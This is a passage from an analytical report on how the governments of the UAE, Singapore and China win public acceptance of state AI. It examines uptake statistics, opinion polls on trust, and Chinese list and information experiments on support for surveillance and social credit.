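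By August more than 100 officials had attended a workshop to begin work on strategy and policy, where the slogan was "Human leads, AI enables" (ANI, 2026, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*). On 27 November the government announced 17 partners for FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). The partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). The same day, the government signed up nine technology companies for a programme to train more than 80,000 government employees (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*).

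Zhao thought promises with a definite number and a deadline were dangerous, but this one is hard to check. The Cabinet's target covered half of "sectors, services, and operations", while the August version covered half of operations, services and tasks. In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, spoke of agents delivering half of federal services, according to the Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026). A ministry might reach 50% of its services by automating its simplest certificates, even if its staff still spend most of their time on harder cases. The deadline is also unclear, because it stayed at "within two years" from the spring to late November. The two years end in the spring of 2028 if counted from the Cabinet's announcement, and in November 2028 if counted from the latest one.

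Al Olama also said that the government puts human safety and quality of life first. Residents have few ways to hold it to that. The 2021 federal data protection law gives people a right to object to automated decisions, but does not apply to government bodies or government data. Courts can annul an administrative decision. The Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, advises on laws but cannot remove the government.

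Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners. A nurse from Kerala chose to come to Dubai and can go home, so her position is closer to Locke's idea of consent than to Hume's example of a man carried aboard a ship asleep. But if she left, she would lose her job, her home and often her family's visas, and she probably was not thinking about AI agents when she came.

### How governments win acceptance

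All three governments use several methods at once.

One way to present AI to the public is to start with useful services. Singapore's immigration authority lets residents clear the border without a passport, according to the Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service*. The system depends on collecting face and eye data, which many people might resist if a minister proposed it in the abstract, but travellers experience it as a shorter queue. They can judge the queue for themselves, but they learn less about where their data goes afterwards.

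The UAE links its AI strategy to national success. In May 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, said the strategy aimed to make the country "the first government in the world" to use agents on such a scale, according to Dubai Media Office. Being first matters to national pride, and the country can achieve it even if a resident's visa renewal takes as long as before. But the link also means a public failure would embarrass the whole country.

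China's 70% and 90% targets apply to ministries, provinces and companies, which pass the pressure down. Most people are never ordered to use AI, but they find that the office they deal with has changed and the old way of doing things is slower or gone. The smart transport system that Zhang and Mora studied shows that a city can meet a mandate without solving the problem behind it.

Singapore has announced some safeguards before the technology was widely used. GovTech, for example, was building a registry of government AI agents before the agents reached most officers. Announcing safeguards early probably reassures people, but it also gives them a standard for judging later failures, as Singapore's government found when it could not keep its privacy promise about TraceTogether.

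**Consultation.** Teo said that industry contributed to Singapore's framework for agents, which the government updated in May 2026 with case studies from companies such as PwC and Workday. Consulting companies makes sense because they know how agents fail and will have to follow the guidance, but they cannot speak for families on social assistance about whether those families mind being assessed with an agent's help.

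**Control of unfavourable news.** The UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime makes it an offence, punishable by prison, to harm the reputation of the state or its institutions online. A resident wrongly refused a permit by an AI agent might risk prosecution by posting about it. Singapore's approach is milder. Under a 2019 law, a minister can order a website to carry a correction next to a statement the minister considers false, and the publisher can appeal to the courts. In China, control often means selecting what gets reported, as in state media's coverage of social credit.

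The first five methods can all give people reasons, some of them good, to accept a system, while the last keeps people from hearing reasons to reject it. People surveyed in these countries may therefore approve of a system partly because nobody was free to report how it failed.

Officials tend to describe the goal as trust or adoption. Teo told her audience in May that test sites such as the one in Punggol, a district where companies try out robots, "help to spread acceptance and adoption". In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, she proposed asking citizens in all the countries that use AI widely, 15 years from now, whether they trust it. If they say no, she said, "we must have failed in some way". This is a demanding test, but it measures acceptance rather than consent.

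### What uptake figures measure

Governments and the press often cite AI uptake as evidence of public support. In the second half of 2025, 64% of people in the UAE and 61% in Singapore used AI, the two highest rates in the world, according to Fintech News Singapore's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The average for North America was about 22%.

The same two figures, 64.0% and 60.9%, appear in a report on the spread of AI that Microsoft published in January 2026. Microsoft estimated the share of people aged 15 to 64 who had used a generative AI product in the period. It based the estimates on anonymised usage data from its own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population.

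The effect of method on adoption estimates is clearest for China. Microsoft put the Chinese rate at about 16%, while the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body that surveys internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft has less data on what happens on Chinese phones and apps, which may explain part of the gap. China also has national adoption targets, which give the center a reason to find a high number.

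Even if the figures are exact, they mostly measure people's own use of private AI products, not their consent to government AI. A student in Singapore who asks ChatGPT to explain a chemistry problem adds to the 61%, and so does a consultant in Dubai who uses it to write a presentation. Neither has used or agreed to an AI agent that assesses social assistance claims. High rates may mean that people find AI useful, and familiarity may make them more relaxed when their government adopts it. But the rates may equally reflect a young, urban workforce with good phones and employers who expect them to use AI.

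Workplace figures raise a different problem, because someone other than the user often decides whether to adopt a tool. AI adoption among Singapore's small and medium-sized firms rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, according to Fintech News Singapore, and the government subsidised some of the tools. A firm counts as an adopter whatever its employees think of the software. Likewise, when a civil servant in Abu Dhabi or Futian uses an agent because her office has adopted it, her use shows only that she complied.

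Suppose a city moves its housing subsidy applications to an AI agent, and 90% of applicants use it in the first year. If the old counter is still open, with the same waiting time and chance of success, the 90% is good evidence that people prefer the agent. If the counter has closed, the figure shows only that 90% of applicants still wanted a subsidy and managed to use the new system. The other 10% may have used a paper form where one remained, asked a relative for help or given up. To tell these cases apart, a government would have to publish both how many people used the agent and what happened to those who did not.

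## What opinion surveys say about trust in government AI

Most international polls about AI and the state ask whether people trust their government to regulate AI, but few ask whether people trust it to use AI on them. A family waiting for a housing subsidy, for example, may be glad that officials go after scam calls made with AI and still not want a program to sort its application.

### Trust in governments as regulators

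The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. On average, 54% said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Singapore came first with 81%, ahead of Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), and the United States came last with 31%. Trust varied within Asia, with Japan second to last and South Korea below average. The results for this question exclude China, although Ipsos supplied Chinese answers to other questions.

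Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 25 countries in the first months of the same year. Its report, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), covers 3,605 Americans and 28,333 adults elsewhere, who were asked how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. They could answer a lot, some, not too much or not at all. In the median country, 55% had a lot of trust or some. The results differ widely from those of Ipsos for many of the 21 countries in both polls.

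| Country | Ipsos: trust the government to regulate AI responsibly | Pew Research Center: trust the country to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | not polled |
| Indonesia | 76% | 74% |
| India | 65% | 89% |
| Argentina | 61% | 33% |
| Germany | 49% | 70% |
| South Korea | 46% | 55% |
| Canada | 40% | 64% |
| Japan | 32% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 44% |

The Ipsos and Pew results differ by ten points or more in 13 of the 21 countries. Ipsos found Argentines 12 points more trusting than Germans, while Pew found them 37 points less trusting. The interviews were at most a few months apart, so opinion probably did not change that much. Question wording may explain part of the gap, because a German who dislikes the government may still trust the country's regulators and courts. The polling method may matter as much, because Ipsos polls mostly online, which in poorer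 countries tends to reach educated people in cities, while Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including Argentina and India. Indonesia's high score and the low American and Japanese scores appear in both polls, so they are fairly reliable, but the other poll does not back up Singapore's 81%.

Some of this trust reflects people's opinion of whoever is in office. In most countries it surveyed, Pew Research Center found that supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, two months into a Republican presidency, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners did, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Easton would have called this specific support, and it should change when the government does. The governing party has never changed in independent Singapore, so nobody can observe how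 much of the 81% would remain if it did.

### Trust in agencies that use AI

In a 2025 survey of trust in public institutions, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes if they used AI in the future. Ratings of 6 or more count as confidence (OECD 2026). On average across member countries, 43% were confident that services would suit individual needs better and 42% that costs would fall. Fewer were confident that agencies would keep humans in charge of critical decisions (37%), treat people fairly (35%), be open about where they use AI (34%) or keep personal data safe (32%).

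Better services and lower costs are results, while the other four outcomes mostly concern procedure. A government that promotes AI by promising faster and cheaper services is therefore making the claim people find easiest to believe, though fewer than half believe it.

About 35% of people were not confident of any of the six outcomes, and 22% were confident of five or six. The OECD calls this 35% "very skeptical", which overstates their skepticism. The group includes anyone who answered a neutral 5 or "don't know" to every question, as well as anyone who answered 0 to every question. For some outcomes, a quarter of all answers were neutral or "don't know", so the group probably includes many people with no firm opinion. Only 40% of respondents said they could explain AI to someone else, and 8% were not familiar with the term. For them, the short definition in the questionnaire may have been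 all they knew about the technology.

The same organisation's 2024 survey came closer to the case of the housing subsidy. In that survey, 40% of people thought it would be good for users if governments used AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes, 25% thought it would not, and 30% were uncertain. In the 2025 survey, the share with no confidence in any outcome was 42% among people with little formal education, 28% among the highly educated, and 40% among people who felt they might face discrimination. People with little education are more likely to need benefits, so those who will deal with these systems most often probably expect the least from them.

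Within a country, people who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not reliably more hopeful than others. Over 40% of people were very sceptical in Norway, where trust in institutions is usually high, and in Estonia, which has some of the most advanced online public services in the world. South Korea and Switzerland had unusually large shares of hopeful people.

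Both findings can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 70% of people in one country trust the government, and 40% of them are hopeful about its AI, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a second country, only 40% trust the government, but 60% of them are hopeful, compared with 40% of everyone else. In both countries, people who trust the government are 20 percentage points more likely to be hopeful. But overall, 34% of people are hopeful in the first country and 48% in the second, because something other than trust has raised hopes in both groups there.

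The OECD also used regression to estimate how people's opinions related to their confidence in the six outcomes, holding other factors constant. People who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident of 0.75 more outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. No other opinion about government was associated with as large a difference. People who could explain AI were confident of 0.74 more outcomes than people who did not know what it was. Believing that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes was associated with confidence in 0.25 more outcomes, and being a man rather than a woman with 0.21 more.

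People who thought their country would cut its greenhouse gas emissions were also confident of 0.39 more outcomes, though emissions seem unlikely to affect anyone's opinion of a benefits chatbot. Both answers probably reflect a general belief that the government is competent, as the OECD also suggests, so regulating AI better might not win people over. Alternatively, some people may give positive answers whatever the question, a problem Birney tried to avoid in China by asking about experiences. The calculation also compares people only with others in the same country, so it cannot explain why South Koreans are more hopeful than Estonians.

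### Singapore beyond the 81%

Singapore, China and the UAE are not OECD members, so nobody there answered these questions. For Singapore, the closest substitutes are surveys by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank. *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (Trajano, Seet and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 1,014 residents from May 2024. About 65% agreed that AI will be used for good and 51% agreed that it will be used to cause harm, so at least 15% agreed with both. When asked whether AI can be ethically trusted, 38% were neutral and almost the same share somewhat agreed.

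RSIS also asked people to list the harms they expected. Of 1,016 answers, 46% concerned scams and other cybersecurity threats, and only 1.6% concerned abuse by authoritarian governments. Singaporeans may worry more about criminals than about their own state, although some may have preferred not to mention the state to a pollster. In the same survey, 29% said they had never used AI. Some of them probably had without knowing it, for example when a map app chose their route, and could hardly have an opinion about a system they had not noticed.

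RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) found that Singapore residents trusted their national government, local universities and military to oversee AI, but had little confidence in international organisations, the United States or China. Their trust is therefore unlikely to reflect only enthusiasm for AI or a general trust in powerful governments. People elsewhere were also wary of the United States and China. Pew Research Center found that, in the median country, 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 27% trusted China.

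Residents who want rules for AI do not necessarily oppose it. Cayabyab and Trajano (2026), in *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore*, found in the May 2024 survey that people who scored higher on a scale of everyday ethical concern were more in favour of both regulation and AI research and use. Older residents used AI less than younger ones and wanted more regulation.

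Other polls have found much less trust than Ipsos did. The consultancy Forrester found that 41% of people in Singapore trusted the national government to manage the risks of AI, about half the Ipsos figure, according to FutureCIO's *Forrester finds gaps in AI knowledge and trust in Singapore*. Even so, people trusted the government more than any other institution. The gap between the two polls probably comes from differences in sampling and question wording, so it is risky to quote either figure alone.

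People can also trust the government in general but doubt that it understands AI. The public relations firm Edelman found that 77% of Singaporeans trusted their government to do what is right (Ang, 2024, *77% of S'poreans trust government to do what is right*). In the same poll, 50% thought regulators did not understand emerging technologies well enough, and 46% worried about being misled.

Jobs are a clearer source of unease. The news site AsiaOne polled 1,258 people in August and September 2026, just after Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had repeated the government's promise of retraining. It found that 47% were only slightly confident or not confident at all that the government could protect workers and manage the disruption. According to AsiaOne's *Nearly 5 in 10 uncertain that workers will be protected* (2026), doubt was more common than average among the unemployed and among people earning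 at least S$8,000 a month. AsiaOne polls its own audience, so the figure may not hold for the whole country. It does not contradict the 81%, because people can trust ministers to punish a company that leaks their data and still expect to lose their jobs to software.

Younger people in Singapore seem especially doubtful. In a poll of 1,347 Singaporeans between December 2025 and February 2026, people under 35 rated AI's effect on individual thinking over the next ten years at -0.75 on a scale from -2 to +2, while older people gave positive ratings, according to AsiaOne's *Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption* (2026). Almost 40% of those under 35 did not use generative AI in their personal lives, compared with 18% of those aged 35 to 54. In 2024, RSIS had found that younger residents used AI more than older ones. Young people may have become less keen on AI since then, but the polls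 also reached different people, and AsiaOne asked only about generative AI.

### The minority behind the averages

Averages can hide disagreement within a population. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka 2023) uses three online surveys from 2018 to 2020 to study people who did not accept government technology. The first survey covered opinions in China of the social credit system, a collection of blacklists, rewards and local scoring schemes. The others covered facial recognition in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and contact-tracing apps in China, Germany and the United States. Of these technologies, only facial recognition is clearly AI. The contact-tracing apps recorded people's movements or encounters, and many social credit schemes used fairly simple technology.

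In China, 9% of respondents opposed facial recognition, compared with 23% in the United Kingdom, 26% in the United States and 32% in Germany. Only 2% of Chinese respondents opposed social credit or contact-tracing apps, while 27% of Germans opposed the apps. China had roughly 850 million internet users in 2019, so if 9% of them opposed facial recognition, that would be more than 75 million people.

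Kostka also counted neutral respondents as doubters, because people in China may choose a neutral answer when they are privately opposed. This raises the share of doubters about facial recognition to 34% in China and 63% in Germany. The true share of Chinese who object probably lies between 9% and 34%, since some neutral respondents must really be neutral, but it could be higher if some opponents said they approved. The survey may also have undercounted doubters because the survey company recruited respondents through apps and websites and offered small rewards, which may have attracted people who like technology.

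Kostka found that people who strongly opposed a technology often did not believe in its benefits, such as security or convenience. The strongest opponents of social credit, for example, tended to think it did not help make companies obey regulations. Privacy concerns mattered too, but less consistently. If disbelief in results creates opponents, a government could win some of them over through performance legitimacy, by showing that a system works. But doubters also tended to distrust the government, so they may not believe its account of what its systems have achieved.

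Germans who expected facial recognition to increase surveillance were less likely to be doubters than other Germans. Kostka suggests that some respondents associated surveillance with public safety. A pollster who asked only whether facial recognition increases surveillance might therefore mistake some supporters of the technology for critics.

### Why some countries are more hopeful

More than 85% of Chinese respondents in the AI Index think that AI does more good than harm, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Zilan Qian cites these figures in an essay for the magazine Asterisk and argues that fear accounts for part of the Chinese optimism. Others attribute the optimism to trust that governments have earned by their results, or to people's recent experience of technology making them richer.

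A single poll cannot establish any of these claims about causes. If people who trust the government are also hopeful about AI, trust may have produced the hope, good experiences with digital services may have produced the trust, or a comfortable income may have produced both. Comparing countries is even harder, because Singapore and the United States differ in size, wealth, press freedom and party politics. Pollsters could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after a government introduces a new AI system. For now, researchers can at least check each explanation against the pattern of answers across countries.

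Singapore best fits the explanation that governments earn trust through results. Trust in its government rose from 70% in 2019 to 76% in 2022, during the pandemic, and was 77% in 2024, according to *More than a Feeling* (2025), an article in the Singapore civil service journal *Ethos*. A later Edelman poll, covered by Marketing-Interactive, put the figure at 76%. In other countries, a similar rise in trust soon faded. If Singaporeans trust their government because it has handled difficult problems well, they may reasonably expect it to handle AI well too.

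The idea that good results produce trust fits other countries badly. Japan has punctual trains, little crime and one of the world's highest life expectancies, but only 32% of Japanese people told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI. Estonians are sceptical about AI in government despite their excellent online services. They may have become used to good services and expect more, as Zhao's argument about rising expectations implies. But if good results can produce either high trust or high expectations, the explanation is very hard to disprove. Results may explain much of Singapore's trust, but they do not explain how countries rank.

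**Prosperity from technology.** Qian points out that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and had built 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. Many people there went from cash to phone payments without ever having a credit card. People who have lived through such changes have good reason to expect the next technology to help too. This would also explain why people in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are hopeful, and why people in Japan and the United States, which became rich long ago, are not. Young Singaporeans grew up after the fastest growth, so they might be less hopeful than their parents, and AsiaOne's poll suggests they are.

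South Korea does not fit this explanation well. Few countries have gone from poverty to wealth as quickly, but South Koreans' trust in their government to regulate AI was below average in the Ipsos poll and average in the Pew Research Center's. At the same time, only 16% told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Past prosperity may make people relaxed about AI without making them trust the government with it. Opinions can also change much faster than living standards. In India, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

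**Fear of being left behind.** Qian traces Chinese enthusiasm for AI partly to the 1990s, when the government closed or restructured much of state industry. More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. For many, the factory had also provided housing, medical care and schools. Meanwhile, people in the south-east were getting rich, and it became common to blame the unemployed for failing to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people believe they must seize each new opportunity because there will not be another.

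Qian writes that people in China once saw learning English as the "last bus", the final chance to avoid being left behind, then learning to code, and now AI. More than 250,000 people in China paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, even though the state had warned about its security risks. A worker in that queue might expect AI to destroy jobs, believe that only people who can use it will keep theirs, and still honestly answer that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Qian cites a survey in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% thought it would replace jobs.

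The polls offer some evidence against this reading. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese respondents to Ipsos were among the most excited about AI products, fewer than half said the products made them nervous, and they were unusually positive about AI's effect on jobs. Frightened people would normally give gloomier answers, if they felt free to. But the question about nervousness covered only AI products, and a person can be calm about a chatbot while dreading what will happen to people who cannot use one.

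Fear also explains eager use of AI better than it explains trust in government. In Qian's account, people hurry to learn to use AI because they expect no help from anyone, including the state, if they fall behind. That gives them no reason to trust a ministry that uses AI on them. The explanation also does not fit Singapore well. Fear of unemployment should push young workers towards AI, but those in AsiaOne's poll used it less at work than older workers did.

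A pollster could test whether fear or prosperity better explains Chinese attitudes to AI by comparing the north-east with the Pearl River Delta in the south, where the same reforms brought factories and jobs. If prosperity is the main cause, people in the delta should be keener to use AI and more hopeful about it than north-easterners. If fear is the main cause, north-easterners should be just as keen to use it but expect less good to come of it.

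## How solid reported approval is in China

Chinese respondents give government technology some of the highest approval ratings in any international poll, but the ratings could mislead. Some people may hide their doubts from pollsters, and others may have no doubts because they don't know how the state uses its systems. Researchers look for hidden doubts with list experiments, which let people express an opinion without revealing it to anyone. To test the effect of missing information, they tell some respondents about a system's repressive uses and compare their answers with those of respondents who weren't told. Most of this research deals with the Communist Party, social credit or surveillance, and only some of the surveillance uses AI.

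### How a list experiment works

An article in China Leadership Monitor describes what it is like to answer a political survey in China. A stranger asks people how satisfied they are with the central government, records the answer and leaves, and they never learn where it goes. Online, they cannot tell whether officials can see their answers. Some people may therefore publicly express opinions they don't privately hold, a behavior the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification.

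A list experiment gives respondents a safer way to answer. Researchers randomly divide them into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, and the other reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the central government". Respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones, so an answer usually doesn't reveal what that person thinks of the sensitive statement. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.00 statements on average and the second with 2.65. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should contribute about 2.00 to both averages, and the other 0.65 must come from the sensitive one. Each person who agrees with it adds one to the count, so about 65% of people agree with it.

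This protection makes the result less precise. If each group has 500 people, and individual counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, the estimate of 65% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for a direct question to the same 1,000 people. The protection also fails for anyone who agrees with all five statements, because their count reveals their opinion of the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless items so that hardly anyone would accept all of them or reject all of them. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked people how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police.

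### Support for the government when people can hide their answers

Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people in China online in the spring of 2018, just after the country abolished presidential term limits. They compared their results with those of the political scientist Wenfang Tang, who had included a list experiment in a national face-to-face survey in 2012 and 2013. Carter, Carter and Schick ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020, and matched their respondents to the census by age, gender, income and province.

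| Survey | What people judged | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, face to face, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang, online, 2018 | Trust in the central government | 90% | 77% |
| | Trust in the city or county government | 72% | 67% |
| | End of the presidential term limit | 60% | 37% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick, online, 2020 | Xi Jinping's leadership | about 94% | 65–70% |
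| | China's system of government is the best for it | 85–89% | just over 50% |

Carter, Carter and Schick used a list experiment to estimate support for the party at between 50% and 70%, compared with about 90% when they asked directly. They consider this range an upper limit, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either. When asked directly, only 8% of people who said they would not protest gave fear of the consequences as their reason, but in the list experiment nearly 40% of respondents did.

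In Nicholson and Huang's survey, people overstated their support least for local government and most for ending the term limit, which lets Xi stay in power indefinitely. The margin of error on the 37% figure is wide enough that a small majority might really have supported the change. Even so, people seem to hide more when questions are closer to the top leadership.

In the same survey, about 44% of those who gave a neutral answer about ending the term limit supported ending it in the list experiment, so slightly more than half did not. Kostka's earlier range for Chinese doubts about facial recognition, from 9% to 34%, depended on whether neutral respondents counted as doubters. If those neutral respondents split the same way, the share of doubters would be about 23%. This is a rough guess, because facial recognition is a very different subject from the presidency.

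### Why the estimates disagree

Tang found a gap of only four points, but two online surveys, by Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) and by Li, Shi and Zhu (2018), found gaps of 25 and 28 points.

Some of the difference may come from Tang's list. Carter, Carter and Schick point out that it included statements an interviewer could check, such as whether someone attends a sports match every week. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also seen respondents count the items on their fingers. People who don't feel anonymous will hide the same opinions when answering a list as when asked directly, so the gap between the two results will be small even if they are hiding a lot.

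The surveys also differed in whom they sampled and when. Online samples contain more young, educated city dwellers, although Carter, Carter and Schick found that educated people supported the party slightly more than others did. Nicholson and Huang think real trust may have fallen somewhat between 2012 and 2018, while the subject became more sensitive. None of these researchers used the same list both face to face and online in the same year, so the effects of method and date are hard to separate. Lists are also imprecise enough that the true figure behind Tang's four-point gap could have been several points higher.

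The anthropologist Jason Hickel argues in *Support for government in China* that the support is mostly real. He notes that list experiments are harder to answer than direct questions, and that people's mistakes may distort the results more than the dishonesty the lists are meant to remove. Even if the list results are right, they show support of about 62% to 77%, compared with 33% for the United States government and 31% for France's in the World Values Survey. The Chinese figures come from a list experiment and the others from direct questions, so the comparison is fair only if Americans and French people have little reason to hide their opinions.

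Hickel also cites Lei and Lu (2017), which uses neither method. Lei and Lu told some respondents that the Communist Party was sponsoring the survey, and those people reported no more trust and skipped no more questions than the others. That suggests they were not afraid, although people who assume the party can read any survey would be equally careful in both groups.

Huang, Intawan and Nicholson (*In Government We Trust*) used an implicit association test, in which a computer times how quickly people match a term such as "government" with good or bad words. The test is meant to record a reaction before the person can censor it. Their Chinese respondents trusted the government by this measure too. But a person's score was unrelated to how much trust they reported when asked, so the result can support the claim that most people feel favourably about the government but does not show that any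 individual told the truth. Carter, Carter and Schick add that a frightened person may learn to associate the government with good words.

The evidence suggests that most people in China support their central government, but that the true share is probably well below 90%. The evidence is much weaker on how many people hide doubts about AI, because nobody seems to have run a list experiment on that subject in China. In *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), Guo and Kostka asked direct questions about digital surveillance and censorship, and recommended that later researchers use list experiments. If people hide more of their doubts as questions come closer to the leadership, they may hide few about a chatbot that renews permits and many more about software that picks out protesters in a crowd.

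### What the social credit system is

Information experiments began with China's social credit system, which makes little use of AI. In 2014 the State Council published a plan for a national system, to be in place by 2020, that would record how trustworthy people and companies were. A unified national system did not follow. By 2018, 43 city governments were running pilots with different rules, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre on China's economy. Most local systems share records between offices. Being on a blacklist can make it harder to travel by train, get a loan or win a government job.

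Liang and colleagues (2018) found that China's social credit system focused mainly on financial and commercial activity, contrary to its reputation in the West as a tool of political control. Some local governments do use it politically, and SCCEI reports that at least ten have rules for punishing petitioners or protesters. These punishments affect few people, and most of the public is unlikely to see them.

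Almost 80% of Chinese respondents support social credit when pollsters ask about it directly, but support drops when the questions are more specific. *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020), by the Berlin China think tank MERICS, reports that between 41% and 57% of students from China approved of each individual measure. The students were not typical of the country, but the measures may also have been easier to dislike than the general idea. The students considered government surveillance a bigger risk than misuse of data by companies, although official media had mostly discussed the companies.

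### Telling people about repressive uses

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether people would still support social credit if they knew it was used for repression. In 2019 they surveyed 750 students at three universities and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read about the system keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about repression, such as punishing someone who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and the control group read about neither.

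The students' average support was 7.5 out of 10. Information about repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points, while information about public order did not raise it, probably because the students had already heard that argument. Xu and his colleagues read 646 reports on social credit from the three most important state media outlets and found that only 2.8% of them, about 18, were negative. Only one sentence in those 18 reports mentioned possible political repression. The information about repression lowered support more among students who got their news only from state media, presumably because it was newer to them.

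In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, support was higher among people who knew about the system from state media. People who already trust the government may prefer state media, so the survey alone doesn't show that coverage affects support, but the experiment suggests that it does. *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 1,600 people in China. Support fell when respondents saw the system as Western media describe it and learned that it monitors social behaviour.

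Support fell from 7.5 to about 6.6, still well above the midpoint of the scale. This suggests that approval of social credit depends partly on what people do not know, but that most of it remains after a short account of the repression. The students who still approved after that account were closer to consent than those who had heard only the official version, though they had no way to leave the system.

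Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, asked whether people's reactions depended on how deeply a technology reaches into private life. They ran the same experiment on two online samples, of 1,049 and 1,084 people, in March and April 2023. Everyone read that cameras and phone tracking had helped to catch criminals and control Covid-19. Some also read that the state used these tools to collect data on citizens' daily lives, some that it used them to suppress people it saw as threats, and some read both. The examples of suppression came from state media reports and included the use of health codes to stop bank customers from withdrawing their money.

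Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The scale had no neutral option because the researchers thought people would use it to avoid answering.

| Type of surveillance | Average support, 1 to 4 | Fall after reading both messages | Fall as a share of average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 0.13 | 4.0% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | 0.18 | 5.4% |
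| Tracking people's location by phone | 2.7 | 0.32 | 11.6% |
| Analysing how people use their phones | 2.2 | 0.28 | 12.6% |

Support varied most by type of surveillance. People who had read both warnings still supported street cameras. Support for analysis of phone use, which covers chats, searches and purchases, averaged 2.2, below the midpoint of 2.5. That average includes people who read the warnings, but removing their effect would raise it only to about 2.3, so support would probably have been below the midpoint without them. A poll that asks about "surveillance" in general would combine a popular measure with an unpopular one.

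The message about suppression generally lowered approval more than the message about data collection. Approval of street cameras fell by 0.15 points with the suppression message and 0.07 with the data collection message. Chen and Zhan suggest that people already know the state collects data but are less familiar with how it can use the data against individuals. They think approval of location tracking fell most because the message reminded people of travel restrictions during the pandemic.

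A check for dishonest answers measured how much more often each person chose "don't know" on political questions than on harmless ones. Adjusting for this did not change the results. The check would catch people who avoid a question but miss those who confidently give a false answer.

### Feelings and real life

Guo and Kostka studied emotions as well as opinions. In June and July 2023 they gave 4,507 people in China a short story, written in nine versions, about a fictional person named Xiao Zhang. In some versions, the authorities recorded Xiao Zhang's payments, travel and chats, or Xiao Zhang's posts kept disappearing. In others, the surveillance or censorship affected everyone, for example through cameras at stations. The control version mentioned neither surveillance nor censorship. Respondents rated how strongly they would feel each of ten emotions in Xiao Zhang's place, and the researchers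 combined the ratings into indices.

All eight stories about surveillance or censorship reduced positive feelings, such as happiness and security. The drop ranged from 0.28 on the index, for surveillance of everyone, to 0.55, for surveillance and censorship aimed at Xiao Zhang. Negative feelings rose clearly in only three groups, all of which had read about surveillance of Xiao Zhang personally, and the increases ranged from 0.32 to 0.48. In Guo and Kostka's analysis, the loss of positive feelings accounted for 40% to 80% of the effect on people's attitudes, and the rise in negative feelings for 3% to 10%.

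These results suggest that many people who learn about surveillance feel less safe without becoming angry. A poll that measured only anger would miss most of the change. This matters for performance legitimacy because safety is one of the main benefits the government offers in return for surveillance.

Guo and Kostka then asked for opinions about the fictional situation and about the government's real digital policies. The story in which Xiao Zhang was personally surveilled lowered the index of attitudes to the fictional situation by 0.53, but the index for real policies by only 0.24. Most of the stories had no clear effect on opinions of real policies. Across all groups, people rated real policies 4.9% more favourably than the fictional situation.

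Guo and Kostka give two possible explanations for the small change in respondents' opinions. Respondents may have censored themselves when the question concerned their actual government, or they may have reassured themselves that nobody would target them. A third possibility is that a story about one invented person told them nothing new about the policies they live under, in which case the small change was honest.

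Before the survey, Guo and Kostka conducted 50 interviews in ten Chinese cities, and these support the idea that surveillance reassures people. One interviewee welcomed cameras outside the home because "only criminals will mind" them. Others said they barely noticed the cameras. People were much more upset by surveillance of their own conversations, and one described feeling disgusted that the messaging app WeChat monitored private chats.

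### How far the experiments reach

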